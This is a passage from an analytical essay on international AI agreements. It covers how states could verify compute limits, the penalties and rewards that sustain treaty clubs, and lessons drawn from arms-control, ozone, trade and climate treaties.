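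All these methods depend on the company giving someone access. The Biological Weapons Convention is a broad agreement that has no inspectors and gives its members no right to inspect one another. It took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members, which promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking this promise can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members, including Russia, has a veto.

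The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could investigate in the city only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

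Western governments had long suspected the programme, but they learned much about its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. This huge violation had lasted for most of two decades, and an insider did more to expose it than any procedure in the treaty.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to strengthen it. They agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories from 1987, but for many years fewer than half did. They also negotiated over inspections until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that inspectors would miss a determined cheat and might expose commercial and defence secrets. This objection has some force, since a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons. AI poses the same difficulty, because a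 data centre can train a harmless model and a dangerous one on the same chips.

American nuclear operators had an easier task because they couldn't hide a power station, and none of them expected to gain from running one badly in secret. The Soviet government evidently expected to gain from its weapons. Most other members of the convention had never wanted such weapons, so the treaty required little of them, and their large number did not restrain the Soviet Union.

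### What the United States and China could check

An agreement between rival governments would need verification that works even when a state tries to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, examines how states could check projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Projects that large are hard to run without large data centres, and states could leave smaller users alone.

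Verification has two parts. A state has to show that the computing it declares follows the rules, and other states have to satisfy themselves that it isn't doing more in secret. Nuclear inspectors learned the importance of the second part in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings at the same site.

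For a declared training run, the proposals could fit together like this:

1. A state declares its data centres, and inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
2. The developer keeps a record of what the chips do, including snapshots of the model as it learns.
3. Inspectors pick parts of the record and repeat them in a small data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably genuine.
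4. They add up the computing time in the verified record and compare it with what the chips could have done.
5. They test the finished model on protected chips that run only code both sides have approved, so the testers learn the result without seeing the model's weights.

The fourth step is compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million, 300,000 are unexplained. A forbidden training run that needed 30 million chip-hours would take more than eight years at that rate. But a hundred such data centres working together could do it in a month, so inspectors have to total the unexplained chip-hours across the whole country.

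Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect verification to become harder as developers learn to spread training across many sites and train models with less computing power. They suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't easily join a large training run.

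### Finding what a state doesn't declare

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory to find hidden computing, since few factories can make them and a secret data centre may be hard to spot. A register could record where each chip is supposed to be. It would miss chips a state acquired before the register began, unless the state declared them.

States could also build monitoring devices into the chips or attach devices to them, but each side would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest several ways to address this. Rivals could design a device together and justify every choice to one another, or each could supply its own security processor for a device that locks unless both processors agree.

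They would also want to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. The chance of picking at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the sampling rate and *n* is the number of compromised devices. At one in a thousand, the chance is about 63% if 1,000 devices are compromised, but less than 10% if 100 are. Sampling is therefore good at catching the large-scale tampering that a secret training run would need, but much worse at catching the handful of compromised devices that might be enough to steal a model.

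Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, any of which could in principle be enough alone. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies' work. If each layer had an independent 30% chance of detecting a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the six would detect it. Using all six would also produce more false alarms than using any one alone. A state that controlled its scientists' families might defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

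### How ready the methods are

Both groups of researchers are optimistic that verification can work but cautious about the tools that exist today. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified and think states could eventually become confident in verification. But they expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the devices have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but it is uncertain how well they would work because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

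Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even at short notice if governments were willing enough to admit inspectors. Most of the methods they describe would take years to develop, though they estimated that developers could probably design and test one kind of monitoring device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Inspectors who can enter a data centre and count chips can often make up for missing technology, so a government that refuses such visits needs the technology more.

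Better equipment can't make up for a badly chosen rule. A model could still be dangerous even if inspectors proved that it used less computing than the limit or passed an agreed test. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate and unsolved problem. Their methods also do little about the misuse of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because an attacker can run one on far fewer chips than the methods cover.

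Verification could expose trade secrets or give whoever controls its equipment too much power over everyone else's computing. Baker and colleagues therefore want the equipment to keep sensitive data confidential, and would require several parties to approve any use of it to shut down chips.

### Why checking can make an agreement more stable

The main argument for verification is that it reduces what a state can gain by cheating and how much it has to fear from cheating by others. In the earlier example of a race between two countries, with a shared cost of 1, both countries get 6 if they are careful, but one that accelerates alone gets 7 and leaves its rival with 3.

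Now suppose that each country has a chance *q* of detecting the other's acceleration early enough to speed up too, in which case both get 5. A cheat can then expect 7 − 2*q*, and its victim 3 + 2*q*:

| Chance of timely detection | Cheat's payoff | Victim's payoff | How sure a country must be of its rival before it stays careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 3 | It accelerates however sure it is |
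| 50% | 6 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% | 5.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 20% |

When the chance of detecting a violation in time rises above 50%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Further improvements reduce the trust that the agreement needs, but even at 90%, one violation in ten would not be detected in time. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification could help states reach an agreement in the first place, as it has before. By the same reasoning, a government that now rejects limits because it expects China or the United States to cheat might accept them if it could check their compliance.

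The example assumes that a country that detects cheating can fully catch up, but that may be impossible if the cheat already has a lasting lead. Inspectors might also find only ambiguous evidence, or a state might refuse to admit them. Baker and colleagues point out that members can treat a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, as they do in nuclear agreements.

The response in the example is also harmful, because the victim punishes the cheat by joining a dangerous race. Both countries would do better if the victim could take away something the cheat values without making AI more dangerous.

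## Rewards for joining and costs for staying out

A government that catches a rival cheating can stop selling chips to the rival, close its market to the rival's products or end a programme of help, rather than race faster. Economists call an arrangement a club if its members can withhold the benefits from outsiders. Safety is a poor benefit for a club to offer because outsiders enjoy it too. Negotiators can address this by linking safety to something that outsiders would lose.

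### How large a penalty has to be

In the coalition model of twenty parties, all twenty stay without any penalty only if each acts on no more than about 18% of the joint benefit. Suppose that a party that leaves now also loses something, such as access to the others' markets. If all twenty are members and each acts on a share *a* of the joint benefit, a party gains this much by leaving:

200*a*² − 39*a* + 0.5

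The penalty has to be at least as large:

| Terms | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.18 | 3.6 | 72 | 65.5 | 65.5 | None |
| *a* = 0.25 | 5 | 100 | 87.5 | 90.75 | 3.25 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 10 | 200 | 150 | 181 | 31 |
| *a* = 1 | 20 | 400 | 200 | 361.5 | 161.5 |

A penalty of 3.25 is less than 4% of what a member gets from the agreement, yet it raises total effort from 72 to 100. Raising effort to 200 requires a penalty nearly ten times as large. Full cooperation requires a penalty of about 81% of a member's payoff, which few governments could impose on one another.

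A reward as large as the threatened penalty would work equally well, but members would have to provide it to all twenty parties for as long as the agreement lasted. If everyone believes the threat, members never have to carry it out, so it uses none of their resources.

Rewards for joining and costs for staying out deter secret cheating only if somebody notices it. When *a* is 0.25, a member that stays and secretly reduces its effort from 5 to 1 gains 8. If the others catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be at least 16 to deter cheating. Better monitoring can therefore make up for weaker penalties.

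### Tools other than punishment

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only when enough parties have joined. If an agreement on full effort needed all twenty parties, nobody could free ride on it. But it is hard to believe that the other nineteen would abandon the agreement if one party refused, because they would do much better by going ahead without that party. A lower threshold is more believable, but it leaves room for free riding. If the agreement needs only fifteen members, each of the fifteen gets 117.5 and each outsider gets 229.5, so parties may hold back in the hope that others will join.

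Members can also pay a reluctant party to join. In the full-effort agreement, nineteen members gain 18.5 each when the twentieth joins. They could give it the 161.5 it needs by paying 8.5 each, and still be better off. But every member would rather receive a payment than make one, so payments work best when an objective test, such as national income, determines who pays and who receives.

Institutions can also publish lists of countries that fall short. This requires neither a fund nor a tariff, but it works only if some readers treat the listed countries differently.

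### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer combined several of these tools. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. From 1990, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. They later banned exports of the chemicals to non-members, and imports from non-members of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

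These bans gave exporters a strong reason to join, because a factory outside the treaty would lose its customers as membership grew. Members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts, but decided this was impractical, since customs officers can't see how a factory cleaned a circuit board. An AI agreement would have the same difficulty if it tried to exclude goods and services produced with the help of an unsafe model.

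The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that consumed few ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members also created a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and members promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged to the treaty.

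The protocol shows what a club can achieve, but its members had an unusually easy problem. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting the chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1,360 billion, even if no other country acted. On those figures the United States, the largest consumer, had no reason to free ride, so the penalties only had to bring in countries with less to gain. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes to sell.

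They also didn't prevent all cheating by producers in member countries. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced about half or more of the increase to eastern China. Instruments in South Korea and Japan could detect the gas in the air, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

### Climate clubs

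In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus tested how large a trade penalty would have to be to sustain cooperation on climate change, where the temptation to free ride is much stronger. Members of his club keep their carbon price at or above an agreed level and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He argues that a tariff based only on the carbon emitted in making each product would be too weak, because most of a country's emissions come from things it doesn't export.

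He simulated the choices of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club held together. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% brought in every region. At $50, securing most of the possible gains took a tariff of 5% or more. At $100, even a 10% tariff, the highest he tried, fell well short. The pattern is the same as in the twenty-party example.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is doubtful. In the twenty-party example, suppose that *a* is 0.25 and that each member's trade restrictions impose a loss of 0.2 on every outsider. A single outsider then loses 3.8, more than the 3.25 needed, and a club of any size attracts new members. Now suppose that every outsider retaliates and imposes a loss of 0.2 on each member. A club of seven or fewer breaks up, because its members lose more from the trade war than they gain, while a club of eight or more grows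 until everyone belongs. A minimum-participation clause set at eight would then be very useful, because no one would have to face retaliation in a club that was too small.

Penalty tariffs may also be illegal. World Trade Organization rules generally require a member to treat imports from all other members alike, with exceptions for measures that protect health, natural resources or national security. Nordhaus wanted governments to change the rules to clearly allow the tariffs. No government formally challenged the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, but those covered a narrow group of products. Governments usually defend limits on AI chips on grounds of national security, an argument that is easier to make for chips than for a tariff on everything a country sells.

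### Pressure without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can pressure countries that never signed anything. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and both the United States and China are now members. Its "grey list" names countries that have agreed to correct serious weaknesses by a deadline. It asks governments to take countermeasures against the few countries on its "black list", which include Iran and North Korea.

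FATF doesn't ask anyone to penalise countries on the grey list, but banks consult it and may charge more or refuse business. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund study, estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Other researchers have found little effect on bank flows to countries on the black list, so the size of the penalty is uncertain. Governments still go to great trouble to get off the grey list. Pakistan, for example, completed 34 actions between 2018 and 2022 before FATF removed it.

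A similar list could name states that supervise their frontier developers badly. Insurers and cloud companies might use it, but they would need a reason to care. Banks have one because regulators can fine them heavily for handling criminal money, whereas a company that buys AI from a badly supervised developer faces no comparable risk.

Lists are also harder to use against powerful countries. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but by late 2025 it had put Russia on neither of its lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. So an AI list would be least likely to name the states that matter most to frontier AI.

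### Chips, cloud computing and the European market

Advanced chips are probably the best thing an AI club could withhold from outsiders. Frontier developers need them in large numbers, and few companies can make them. Unlike a threat to resume racing, withholding chips also reduces the danger directly, because an outsider with fewer chips is less able to build a dangerous model.

The number of states that must agree to withhold a product depends on how many can supply it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could block their sale on its own. If five countries make some other component or a good substitute for it, all five must refuse to sell. This is a weakest-link problem, because one willing seller is enough to defeat the ban.

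A supplier can close a cloud computing account as soon as a customer breaks the rules, but it can't easily recover a chip it has shipped. Cloud access is therefore a better reward than chips for continued good conduct, though a government that fears being cut off will prefer to own its chips.

The European Union can deny AI developers access to its market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict the model or order its withdrawal. A company with many European customers would accept burdensome duties to avoid these penalties, but one that sells nothing in Europe has no reason to. Withdrawing a model would also harm the European businesses that rely on it, so companies may doubt that the Commission would ever use this power against a leading developer.

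### Computing power and training for poorer countries

Most states have no frontier developer to restrain, so they would join a club for the benefits it offers. The regional pools of processors proposed at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 could be a valuable reward, since the operators could reserve computing time for members that report incidents or require safeguards on the models they host. Training officials to test models gives a country a reason to join but much less reason to stay, because the officials keep what they have learned.

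Twenty-nine countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. China's President Xi Jinping called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Training and technical help would be an obvious way to attract members, but WAICO had announced no such programme at its founding. Chinese open-weight models can't serve as a reward for membership, because a country can download them without joining. WAICO would need to offer something scarcer, such as computing time or engineers who can adapt a model to a local language.

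The United States is courting some of the same countries, and competition between offers can weaken the conditions attached to them. If two clubs offer a country equally valuable help but one requires more burdensome safeguards, the country is likely to choose the other. The stricter club may then lower its requirements to compete.

### Pax Silica and China's draft export controls

The main American club is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI needs. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, expecting stronger supply chains and new business for European companies (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

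On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration. The US State Department named ten signatories: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They broadly defined the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, from manufacturing know-how to ports, and proposed five working groups. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) reproduces much of the department's account. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days, but ten days later the Chinese press still counted nine partners of the United States.

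The declaration creates little that members could withhold from non-members. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, notes that the signatories have no shared list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. Even so, some EU governments feared that the definitions were vague enough to let Washington press them into new restrictions. They remembered a 2025 American plan to ration advanced chips to several EU members, which the Trump administration withdrew before it took effect.

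The rewards are uncertain too. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, worth up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent. In June, Focus Taiwan (2026) also described a training scheme with Stanford University for engineers and entrepreneurs from member economies.

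Pax Silica is an agreement about supply, and its members promise one another nothing about the safety of frontier models. By August, 35 countries had signed a related statement committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That commitment could make it awkward for a signatory to require testing before release. The initiative shows that access to American technology can attract many partners, but the United States has so far used this appeal for purposes other than safety.

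China can also restrict supply. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites and apps or technology that is already public, so user states could keep using most of what they now get from China. The controls could become a club if the ministry gave licences more readily to members of WAICO, but for now no country can get easier terms by joining a group.

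### Do clubs against a rival make safety cooperation harder?

China's official response to Pax Silica has been hostile. The day after the San Francisco signing, a foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" in AI. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". A government that sees a club as an attempt to hold it back has good reason to suspect its members when they propose training limits or data centre inspections. It may also refuse to show inspectors how many chips it has, since the number would reveal how well the restrictions are working.

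So far, though, the dispute over supply has not ended contact on safety. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen four days after the signing, their third meeting of 2026. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their earlier meetings had produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks. This commitment is very shallow, and nobody can tell whether the two governments would have agreed on more without the chip controls.

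Other countries have not had to choose a side either. Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, was also due to join Pax Silica in June, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026).

Defenders of such clubs can reply that only valuable goods give leverage. China would not accept inspections in return for minor benefits such as seminars, and chips are among the few things it wants enough. The United States and China have already bargained over chip and mineral supplies. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how the United States eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while China suspended its controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026.

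This reply is right about the value of chips, but a valuable good gives leverage over safety only if the other side can get it by behaving more safely. In the twenty-party example, a penalty of 31 keeps a member in because the member would lose 31 by leaving. If the others would deny it those goods either way, it would lose nothing extra by leaving, and the agreement could be no deeper than one without a penalty. If an American ban on the best chips stayed in place whatever China did about safety, it might slow Chinese developers, but it would give them no reason to accept limits. The 2026 bargains have the opposite weakness, because if the United States gives up a control in exchange for minerals, it can't also offer to lift that control in exchange for inspections.

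Leverage may also shrink over time, since a country that can't buy chips has a strong incentive to make its own. If the penalty in the example fell from 31 to 15.5, the deepest agreement that could keep all twenty parties would produce a total effort of about 155, down from 200.

The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-members that met its limits is a useful model. A chip club could publish the safeguards a country must adopt and the chips it could then buy, and apply the same test to rivals and friends. China might still refuse, and the United States might be unwilling to sell its best chips to a military competitor on any terms. In that case, the United States would have to offer goods it can safely share, such as older chips or supervised cloud access, and accept that these will secure only modest promises.

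## Exits, revision and gradual deepening

A government may accept only a modest promise because it can't tell what a larger one will require. If it agreed today to delay every new frontier model by three months, it might find in two years that a rival outside the agreement had moved ahead, or that its own voters wanted the delay to end. It will probably agree to more if it can later suspend the duty, revise it or leave the agreement. But that freedom also makes the other members less sure it will keep its promise.

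### The right to leave

Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares an exit clause to an insurance policy because it limits how badly the agreement can turn out for members, which makes countries more willing to join. He reports that 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties had such a clause, although more than half of the security agreements in the sample did not. If leaving is too easy, members will leave whenever a duty becomes inconvenient, and the others will invest less in complying. If leaving is too hard, countries may refuse to join, or break the rules when complying becomes more burdensome.

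Agreements that restrict withdrawal usually do so by requiring notice, most often of six or twelve months. The departing member remains bound during that period, which gives the others time to respond. In an AI agreement, they could also keep inspecting its data centres. Notice is less useful if the member prepares before its obligations end, for instance by collecting enough chips to start a forbidden training run on the day they do. The agreement would therefore have to cover large chip purchases as well.

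The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of the few treaties that require a member to explain why it is leaving, and it also requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that only one day of notice remained. Even so, other members can check a public reason. If a state said it was leaving an AI agreement because a rival had cheated, they could investigate the rival.

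### Paying to suspend a duty

An escape clause lets a member temporarily suspend a duty without leaving or breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) explains why most trade agreements have one. In its model, two governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each faces unpredictable pressure at home to protect its industries. Without an escape clause, strong enough pressure will eventually make one of them defect, and cooperation will end. The clause lets a government raise its trade barriers for a while, pay a penalty that everyone can see, and then return to cooperation. The institution only has to confirm that the government paid, so it needs no power of enforcement.

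The size of the penalty matters a great deal. Suppose that one year in ten is bad, and that suspending a duty for a year is worth 1 to a member in an ordinary year and 10 in a bad one. A member that leaves altogether also escapes the duty, but loses 8 in future cooperation.

| Price of suspending | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Suspends | Suspends |
| 5 | Complies | Suspends, then returns |
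| 12 | Complies | Leaves for good |

Any price between 1 and 8 for using the escape clause keeps the member in the agreement and makes it comply nine years out of ten. A price of 12 has the same effect as having no escape clause, though it looks stricter. At that price, with twenty members whose bad years are independent, there would be an 88% chance of at least one leaving in the first year.

Rosendorff and Milner find some support for this in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). A country that used its main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept retaliation, and countries used the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules against dumping, meaning unfairly cheap exports, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on, because these required no compensation. The two procedures also required different evidence, so compensation may not explain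 the whole difference. But negotiators evidently thought the main clause's terms too harsh. When they created the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT in 1995, they ruled out retaliation for the first three years that a country used the clause.

A country that uses an escape clause can be required to wait before using it again, rather than pay money. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, show that such a rule can make members better off. Outsiders can't see how much pressure a government is under, so any government can exaggerate it. If using the clause means losing it for several years, a government has a reason to save it for when it really needs it.

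An AI agreement could let members suspend duties such as reporting deadlines if they compensate for it. A developer might skip part of an outside review to release an urgent security tool, and in return accept a longer review of its next model. Suspending safeguards is much more dangerous, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. If someone used those weights in a biological attack, a country could hardly compensate its partners the way it can for a year of tariffs.

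The main American-Soviet arms control treaties let either side withdraw after giving notice but not suspend its obligations. Rosendorff and Milner think this is because leaders face fewer surprises at home over weapons than over trade. Another possible reason is that a temporary breach can bring a permanent military advantage, which would also apply to frontier AI.

### Depth and flexibility in 587 trade agreements

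If flexibility makes governments more willing to accept demanding duties, deeper agreements should contain more of it. Baccini, Dür and Elsig tested this in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, using 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. They measured depth by counting how many of 48 provisions each agreement contained, on subjects such as services, investment and technical standards. They measured flexibility by how many of four common escape clauses an agreement had and, separately, by how many years members could take to cut their tariffs.

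The deepest trade agreements were 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to contain all four escape clauses (with an error range of 52 to 71 points). They also allowed about eight more years for tariff cuts. These estimates control for differences in the members' wealth, trade and political systems.

The relationship between depth and escape clauses was stronger among non-democracies, whose shallow agreements averaged 1.95 escape clauses and whose deep ones averaged 3.64. Between democracies, shallow agreements averaged 2.88 and deep ones 3.57. Baccini and colleagues suggest that democratic governments want less visible ways to protect an industry, even in a shallow agreement, because voters punish obvious tariffs.

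Agreements with more escape clauses also had more limits on using them, such as a rule that a clause expires once the tariff cuts are complete. One would expect this if negotiators worried about abuse.

The study can't show that flexibility made the deep agreements possible. Baccini and colleagues think that trade negotiators usually first decide how ambitious to be, and that threatened industries then lobby for ways out. Either explanation would produce the same pattern. Like the study by Bernauer and colleagues, this one measures depth only by what the texts contain. Still, it is good evidence that demanding texts can also contain escape clauses.

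### Three routes to a deeper agreement

Escape clauses help members accept more at the start. Negotiators can also start with little and add to it later, and they have tried at least three ways of doing so:

| Route | First step | How it is meant to deepen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and protocols | A general treaty with regular meetings and shared research | Later treaties, called protocols, add specific duties for those that sign them | Important members refuse to sign the protocols |
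| Pledge and review | Each member writes its own pledge | Members review progress at intervals and make stronger pledges | Nobody can make a member pledge more |
| Committed members first | A small group accepts strict rules | Others join later and accept the existing rules | Outsiders don't want to join, or weaken the rules once inside |

European countries took the first route with air pollution. Their 1979 convention required little more than research and consultation. In 1985 a smaller group signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, though several of them had already planned cuts that large, and Britain and Poland stayed out. Britain did sign a second sulphur protocol in 1994, which set a different target for each country based partly on how much acid its soils and lakes could absorb. Moving from the convention to this protocol took fifteen years, whereas the ozone negotiators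 went from a framework convention to the Montreal Protocol in two.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 for the third route, admitting states in order of their enthusiasm. They found that this generally leads to deeper cooperation than including everyone from the start. In Gilligan's illustration, eleven states are ranked by how strict a pollution limit they prefer. If all eleven were founders, they would adopt the sixth state's preferred limit, while the first five alone would adopt the third state's stricter one. If the other six joined later and any change needed three-quarters of the votes, the stricter limit would survive, because only eight of the eleven states would vote to loosen it and nine votes would be needed.

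If all eleven states are founders, the five that want a stricter limit can never get the nine votes needed to tighten it. If only the first five are founders, eight of the eleven members will want a looser limit once the other six have joined, one vote short of the nine needed to loosen it. If a simple majority could change the rules, the newcomers would loosen the limit to the sixth state's preference and the advantage would disappear.

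The European Union grew in roughly this way, from six founders to 27 members. Applicants have to adopt its existing laws, and they do so because they want access to its market and funds. The example assumes that the sixth state would rather accept the strict limit than stay out, which the coalition models give good reason to doubt. An AI agreement that started with a few careful developers would need to offer the rest some benefit, and to attract them before they could build dangerous systems of their own.

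### Did wider membership weaken the GATT and the WTO?

The world trading system is a useful test of what happens as an institution gains members. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the GATT or the WTO. Their main analysis used 681,086 yearly observations of imports between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012. It controlled for lasting features of each pair, such as distance, and for anything that affected a country's trade as a whole in a given year.

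When the GATT had ten members, belonging to it raised trade between two members by about 20%. By the time it had about 60, in the mid-1960s, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO followed the same pattern. Its effect was largest in 1995, when it had 98 members, and had faded by about 2005, when it had roughly 148. (The draft puts the 1995 effect at about 48%, but its published coefficients imply about twice that.)

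Bearce and colleagues blame the practice of deciding by consensus. Each new member could block new rules, and under the GATT a country could even block a ruling against itself. WTO members began a new round of trade talks in 2001 and had not completed it fourteen years later.

The evidence is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. Under a stricter method that also counts pairs of countries with no trade, the WTO's effect still shrank as its membership grew, but the GATT had no clear effect at any size. The estimates are also averages over all pairs of members, so they would fall if newcomers opened their markets less than the founders had, even if the founders traded as freely as before. The decline therefore doesn't show that widening made the founders' cooperation any shallower.

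Large groups can sometimes deepen their cooperation. The negotiations that created the WTO involved more than a hundred countries and extended trade rules to services and intellectual property. The United States and the European Community pressed the others to accept the whole package by leaving the old GATT for the new organisation, so a country that rejected it would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Few groups of states could make such a threat over AI.

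In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov (2021) studied 234 trade agreements and found that larger groups had shallower first agreements but not shallower follow-up agreements. They suggest that members learn from the first agreement how to cooperate more deeply. However, groups whose first agreement went badly may never negotiate a second, so follow-ups could look better than first agreements even if nobody learned anything.

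### The record of the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is the largest trial of pledge and review. Each country is supposed to submit a stronger pledge every five years, but there is no penalty for making a weak pledge or failing to meet it.

Emissions have continued to rise, but more slowly. They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, reaching 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's yearly report. At the old rate, they would have been about 8% higher. The agreement appears to have achieved nothing if emissions are compared with their level when it was signed, but it may have slowed their growth. Part of the slowdown has other causes, especially the falling price of solar power. But the UN report also contains evidence that climate policies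 reduce emissions, in a passage reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

The pledges have nearly stopped improving. When countries adopted the agreement, their existing policies were expected to lead to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) now puts the figure at 2.7°C, but finds that progress has stalled for five years. If every country met its targets for 2030 and 2035, warming would still reach 2.6°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the UN also estimates 2.6°C under present commitments.

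Under the Paris Agreement, governments are promising little more than their present policies would deliver, so their promises are fairly easy to keep. About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, which together would cut emissions by 11% to 15% between 2025 and 2035. Keeping the overshoot of the agreement's 1.5°C goal as small as possible would require a 45% cut.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026 after giving a year's notice. Climate Action Tracker estimated that removing the American targets added 0.06 to 0.07°C to projected warming, not counting any effect on what other countries were willing to promise.

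Countries failed to strengthen the UN climate process at COP31, the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey. The hosts proposed a "pact" without clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that often criticizes rich countries' positions.

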